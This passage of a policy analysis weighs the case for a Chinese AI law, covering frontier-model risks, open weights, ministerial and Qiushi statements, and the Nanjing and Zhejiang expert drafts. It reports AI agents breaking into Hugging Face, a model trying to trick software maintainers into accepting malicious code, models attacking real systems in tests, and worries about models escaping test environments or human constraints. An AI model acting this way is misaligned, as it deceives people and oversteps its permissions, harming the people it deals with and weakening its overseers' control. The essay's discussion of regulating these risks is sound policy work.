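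Guangming Daily also raises a more distant concern, citing a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI systems will be able to create their own successors without human help. The newspaper concludes that people might then be unable to correct mistakes after they happen. This is one person's forecast, and much weaker evidence than the model weights already in circulation.

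Publishing a model's weights can also prevent harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and stopped the attack, according to the same article. A law that had kept GLM-5.2 off the market would have removed that defence. A release cannot be undone, which is a good reason to test a model first but does not by itself justify banning publication.

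**Gaps in the present duties.** Some Chinese legal scholars and company experts accept that the present duties have gaps. According to AI Safety in China, a group of them wrote in *Science* in 2025 that Chinese regulation focuses on service providers and exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. The group included Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the first two expert drafts of an AI law, as well as Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek.

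The *Science* article treats this mainly as a strength, because it leaves room for innovation. But it also recognises "extreme risks" from misuse of open models, suggests "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, and says Chinese developers should provide better evidence that their safety measures work. People from Alibaba and DeepSeek signed the article, although their companies would have to provide this evidence. Their companies could also benefit from the simpler and more consistent rules it calls for, perhaps in a single AI law.

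Ethics review and cybersecurity reporting both apply to laboratories, so they are not entirely exempt. But neither requires them to test models for dangerous abilities, and models can do damage before release. Guangming Daily reports that the British AI Security Institute ran 122 tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and saw unauthorised actions in 10 of them. In the worst case, a model tried to trick the maintainers of a software project into accepting malicious code.

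CAICT tried to reproduce such behaviour and found that some frontier models would attack real systems under certain test conditions. Hu Naying, who helps run safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, describes the work in *AI越界警示* (2026). Hu says the incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, but wants clear safety responsibilities for high-risk training and testing, and independent tests of highly autonomous models before release.

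The claim that a statute is needed is the weakest premise as it stands, although the CAC and MIIT do need a basis in higher law for new duties. State Council rules also normally cap the fines they can create by departmental measure alone at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where the violation has harmed life, health or financial security. These amounts are negligible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of yuan on training.

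But the State Council could issue a regulation with larger fines without waiting for the legislature. The ministries could also extend the list for expert re-examination.

A statute would be most useful for authorizing drastic powers. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that he wants strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse. Stopping a company's research for months is a severe restriction, so the legislature should decide when officials may do it. A statute would also help officials, who might otherwise spend the first days of an emergency arguing about their authority.

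### The case for softer rules

The opposing argument also has four premises:

- AI changes too quickly for a statute.
- Officials can revise standards every year.
- An early law may hold back development.
- The state already has other levers over companies.

**The pace of change**

According to AI Safety in China, two state media articles argued in April 2026 that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified AI law and that such a law would be too rigid. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) describes the problem as the Collingridge dilemma. Officials can easily steer a technology early on, before they know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, it has spread so widely that it is hard to change.

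China's record gives this premise some support. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and the legislature did not amend it until October 2025. By then, chatbots had become everyday products. A 2017 AI law that defined dangerous systems by the technology of the time would not have covered chatbots.

A law could require developers of the most capable models to test them, while standards set details such as the tests and thresholds. Reviewing the rules regularly, as Wang promises, would also help. The Collingridge dilemma is as much an argument against waiting as against acting early.

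TC260 has issued a new version of its Safety Framework every September since 2024, and no legislature is likely to update a law that often. Hu writes that methods for assessing research and testing, dangerous autonomous abilities, and systems already in use are still incomplete. Hu does not use this point to oppose legislation, but it favours standards, because a law that required a test nobody knows how to run properly could produce paperwork and false confidence.

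However, a body that can quickly add safeguards can also remove them, as TC260 did when it dropped the weapons warning from its filing standard. Even without perfect tests, a law could require laboratories to protect their model weights from theft and to report when models escape from test environments.

Supporters of softer rules often point to Europe as evidence that strict rules slow AI development. Zhou Li describes complaints about the AI Act's strict requirements and soon after notes that only 13% of EU companies use AI, far fewer than in China or the United States. The Act can explain little of that gap, because its rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. Zhou Li also mentions Europe's dependence on American capital and Nvidia chips, which seem likelier causes.

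Chinese developers have done well without an AI law. Worldwide downloads of Chinese models have passed 10 billion, an NDRC spokesman said in TMTPost's *将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). In the same statement he promised to speed up work on the AI law, so the agency evidently does not think a law would conflict with that success.

Companies already complain that the present rules duplicate compliance work, require too many procedures before they can act, and burden small firms heavily, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026). One law could merge some of those procedures and add safety duties only for the few developers of frontier models. That would mean less work for a shop that uses another company's chatbot and more for DeepSeek. The worry that a law would hold back development is therefore a poor argument against a narrow law, though a good one against a law that is broad and badly drafted.

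The state can also delay a filing, remove an app or refuse an export licence. The big platforms closed their custom chatbots early, which shows that companies respond to such pressure. Existing statutes also apply to AI development when it involves personal data. Procuratorate Daily reports that in September 2025 police penalised a supplier of AI training data that had processed facial data without the required assessment.

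In *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (translated by Cowhig, 2026), Zou Xuegeng of China University of Political Science and Law defends the present approach. Zou argues that the new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law treats AI neither as merely a danger to contain nor as a privileged field exempt from regulation. Zou's examples are face-swapping and voice cloning, where victims know they are victims and courts can help them. The argument is less convincing for an unreleased model that can plan attacks on power stations. The police could act against the data supplier because a statute covered facial data, but no statute covers a model's dangerous abilities.

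Some people on both sides disagree mainly about timing. Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same CASS law institute as Zhou Hui, wants rules for particular fields first and a unified law later. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi says lawmakers should first understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the existing rules work. None of these conditions has a clear test, so a cautious legislature could keep postponing the law. But Zhi also thinks the requirements for filing, transparency and safety assessment should eventually move from departmental measures to a higher legal rank. Zhou Hui rejects "develop first, regulate later", but concedes that Chinese lawyers have reached no consensus on a comprehensive law.

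### The minister and the Party journal

In September 2026 State Security Minister Chen Yixin called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. He asked for a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Including research would extend the law well beyond public chatbots. He did not say whether he wanted one law or several.

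Chen's reasons differ from those in the *Science* article. According to the financial site JRJ, he lists six kinds of risk: threats to political security, such as hostile forces using AI to spread rumours; cyberattacks; espionage; technological monopoly; strains on social governance; and warfare. He does not list loss of control. A law based on his list could give officials much more power over AI without requiring anyone to check whether a model can help make a pathogen.

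*Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, went further in November. Its essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published under the name Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says AI might develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, and could even threaten human survival. It also reports that criminals used AI in 2026 to attack the water and power systems of several cities around the world, but does not name the cities.

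The essay, which is about global governance, calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and for safety red lines that nobody may cross. It also calls for flexible rules, room for industry to experiment, and respect for each country's choice of regulatory model. Although its call for laws and red lines sounds like support for a binding law, it does not call on the NPC to pass any legislation. A shorter version on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November repeated the warning about human survival but left out the remedies.

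Wang's announcement falls between the two. According to Sina Finance, he also said that day that the year's AI incidents were a challenge no single company, industry or country could solve, and he called for shared safety standards, vulnerability notices and risk warnings. None of the three statements contains a binding rule on dangerous AI, but all of them make such rules easier to propose.

### How the expert drafts differ

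Four groups of scholars have published drafts of an AI law, none of which is an official bill. The groups at CASS and China University of Political Science and Law published theirs first, and each draft is about 30 pages long.

Scholars at Nanjing University followed on 9 April 2026 with a draft "basic law" of only 13 pages. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier proposed four parallel laws: a basic law and separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. The draft leaves most details to later rules, so on its own it would settle few of the questions about frontier models.

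Zhejiang University's draft, released on 24 September, has 99 articles, cut from 174. Its authors visited more than 20 companies. Sun Xiaoxia, who presented its central idea, argues that risk comes from a poor match between three things, as Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reports:

- **Ability to act**, in four levels, from assisting people to acting autonomously.
- **Cognitive maturity**, also in four levels, which covers accuracy, recognising errors, staying within limits and letting humans take over.
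- **The task**, in three levels, according to how much harm could follow and whether anyone could reverse it.

Sun's example of a mismatch is giving a task on which people's safety depends to a system that can work continuously but cannot reliably recognise when something is abnormal. An automatic controller for a chemical plant could easily fit that description. Under the draft, an operator might move the system to simpler work instead of scrapping it.

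The table compares the two 2026 drafts with the views of Zhou Hui and the other *Science* authors.

| Subject | Zhou Hui and the *Science* authors | Nanjing draft | Zhejiang draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | More caution and better safety evidence; Zhou Hui adds a power to suspend dangerous work | High-risk activities include those with capabilities such as automated decision-making or social mobilisation that may cause systemic risk | Graded by ability, maturity and task, with a new assessment when the system or task changes |
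| Research | Now exempt; Zhou Hui wants the law to cover design, development and training | Duties for developers as well as providers and users | Covers research and testing; nobody may even develop a banned application |
| Open-weight models | Now exempt, with a warning about extreme risks | "Cross-border diffusion" could cover a model that people download worldwide | Sun mentions no special rule |
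| Public safety | Zhou Hui cites threats to human survival | Bans uses that harm national security or involve terrorism; treats activities affecting life and safety as high-risk | Presumes that tasks involving public safety are high-impact |

The Zhejiang draft would most restrict a laboratory whose model can plan attacks on power stations. If the list of banned applications included such a model, the laboratory could not build it. Otherwise, planning these attacks would probably count as a high-impact task because it concerns public safety, even if the laboratory described it as a test of defences. The Nanjing draft also gives duties to developers, but it bans particular uses, so its bans might not cover a model that nobody had used for an attack.

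Sun concedes that the Zhejiang team has not yet worked out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, or how an assessment should affect liability in court. The draft's requirement to assess each version, use and setting is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because a company that publishes a model's weights cannot know what others will use it for. For those models, testing what the model can do before publication would work better than assessing its task.

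A local law may try something like this first. Hangzhou's draft regulation on the AI industry has a separate chapter on open source and proposes graded safety assessments for it, according to *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026). The city opened the draft for comment until 27 August 2026. The Zhejiang team worked on its national draft alongside research for Hangzhou's local legislation. The assessments may be light, because the city's main aim is to promote its AI industry and the draft also offers protection from some liability over open-source data. Their value for public safety will depend on whether the highest grade accounts for a model's potential to help with cyberattacks and weapons, and whether a model given that grade can still be published.
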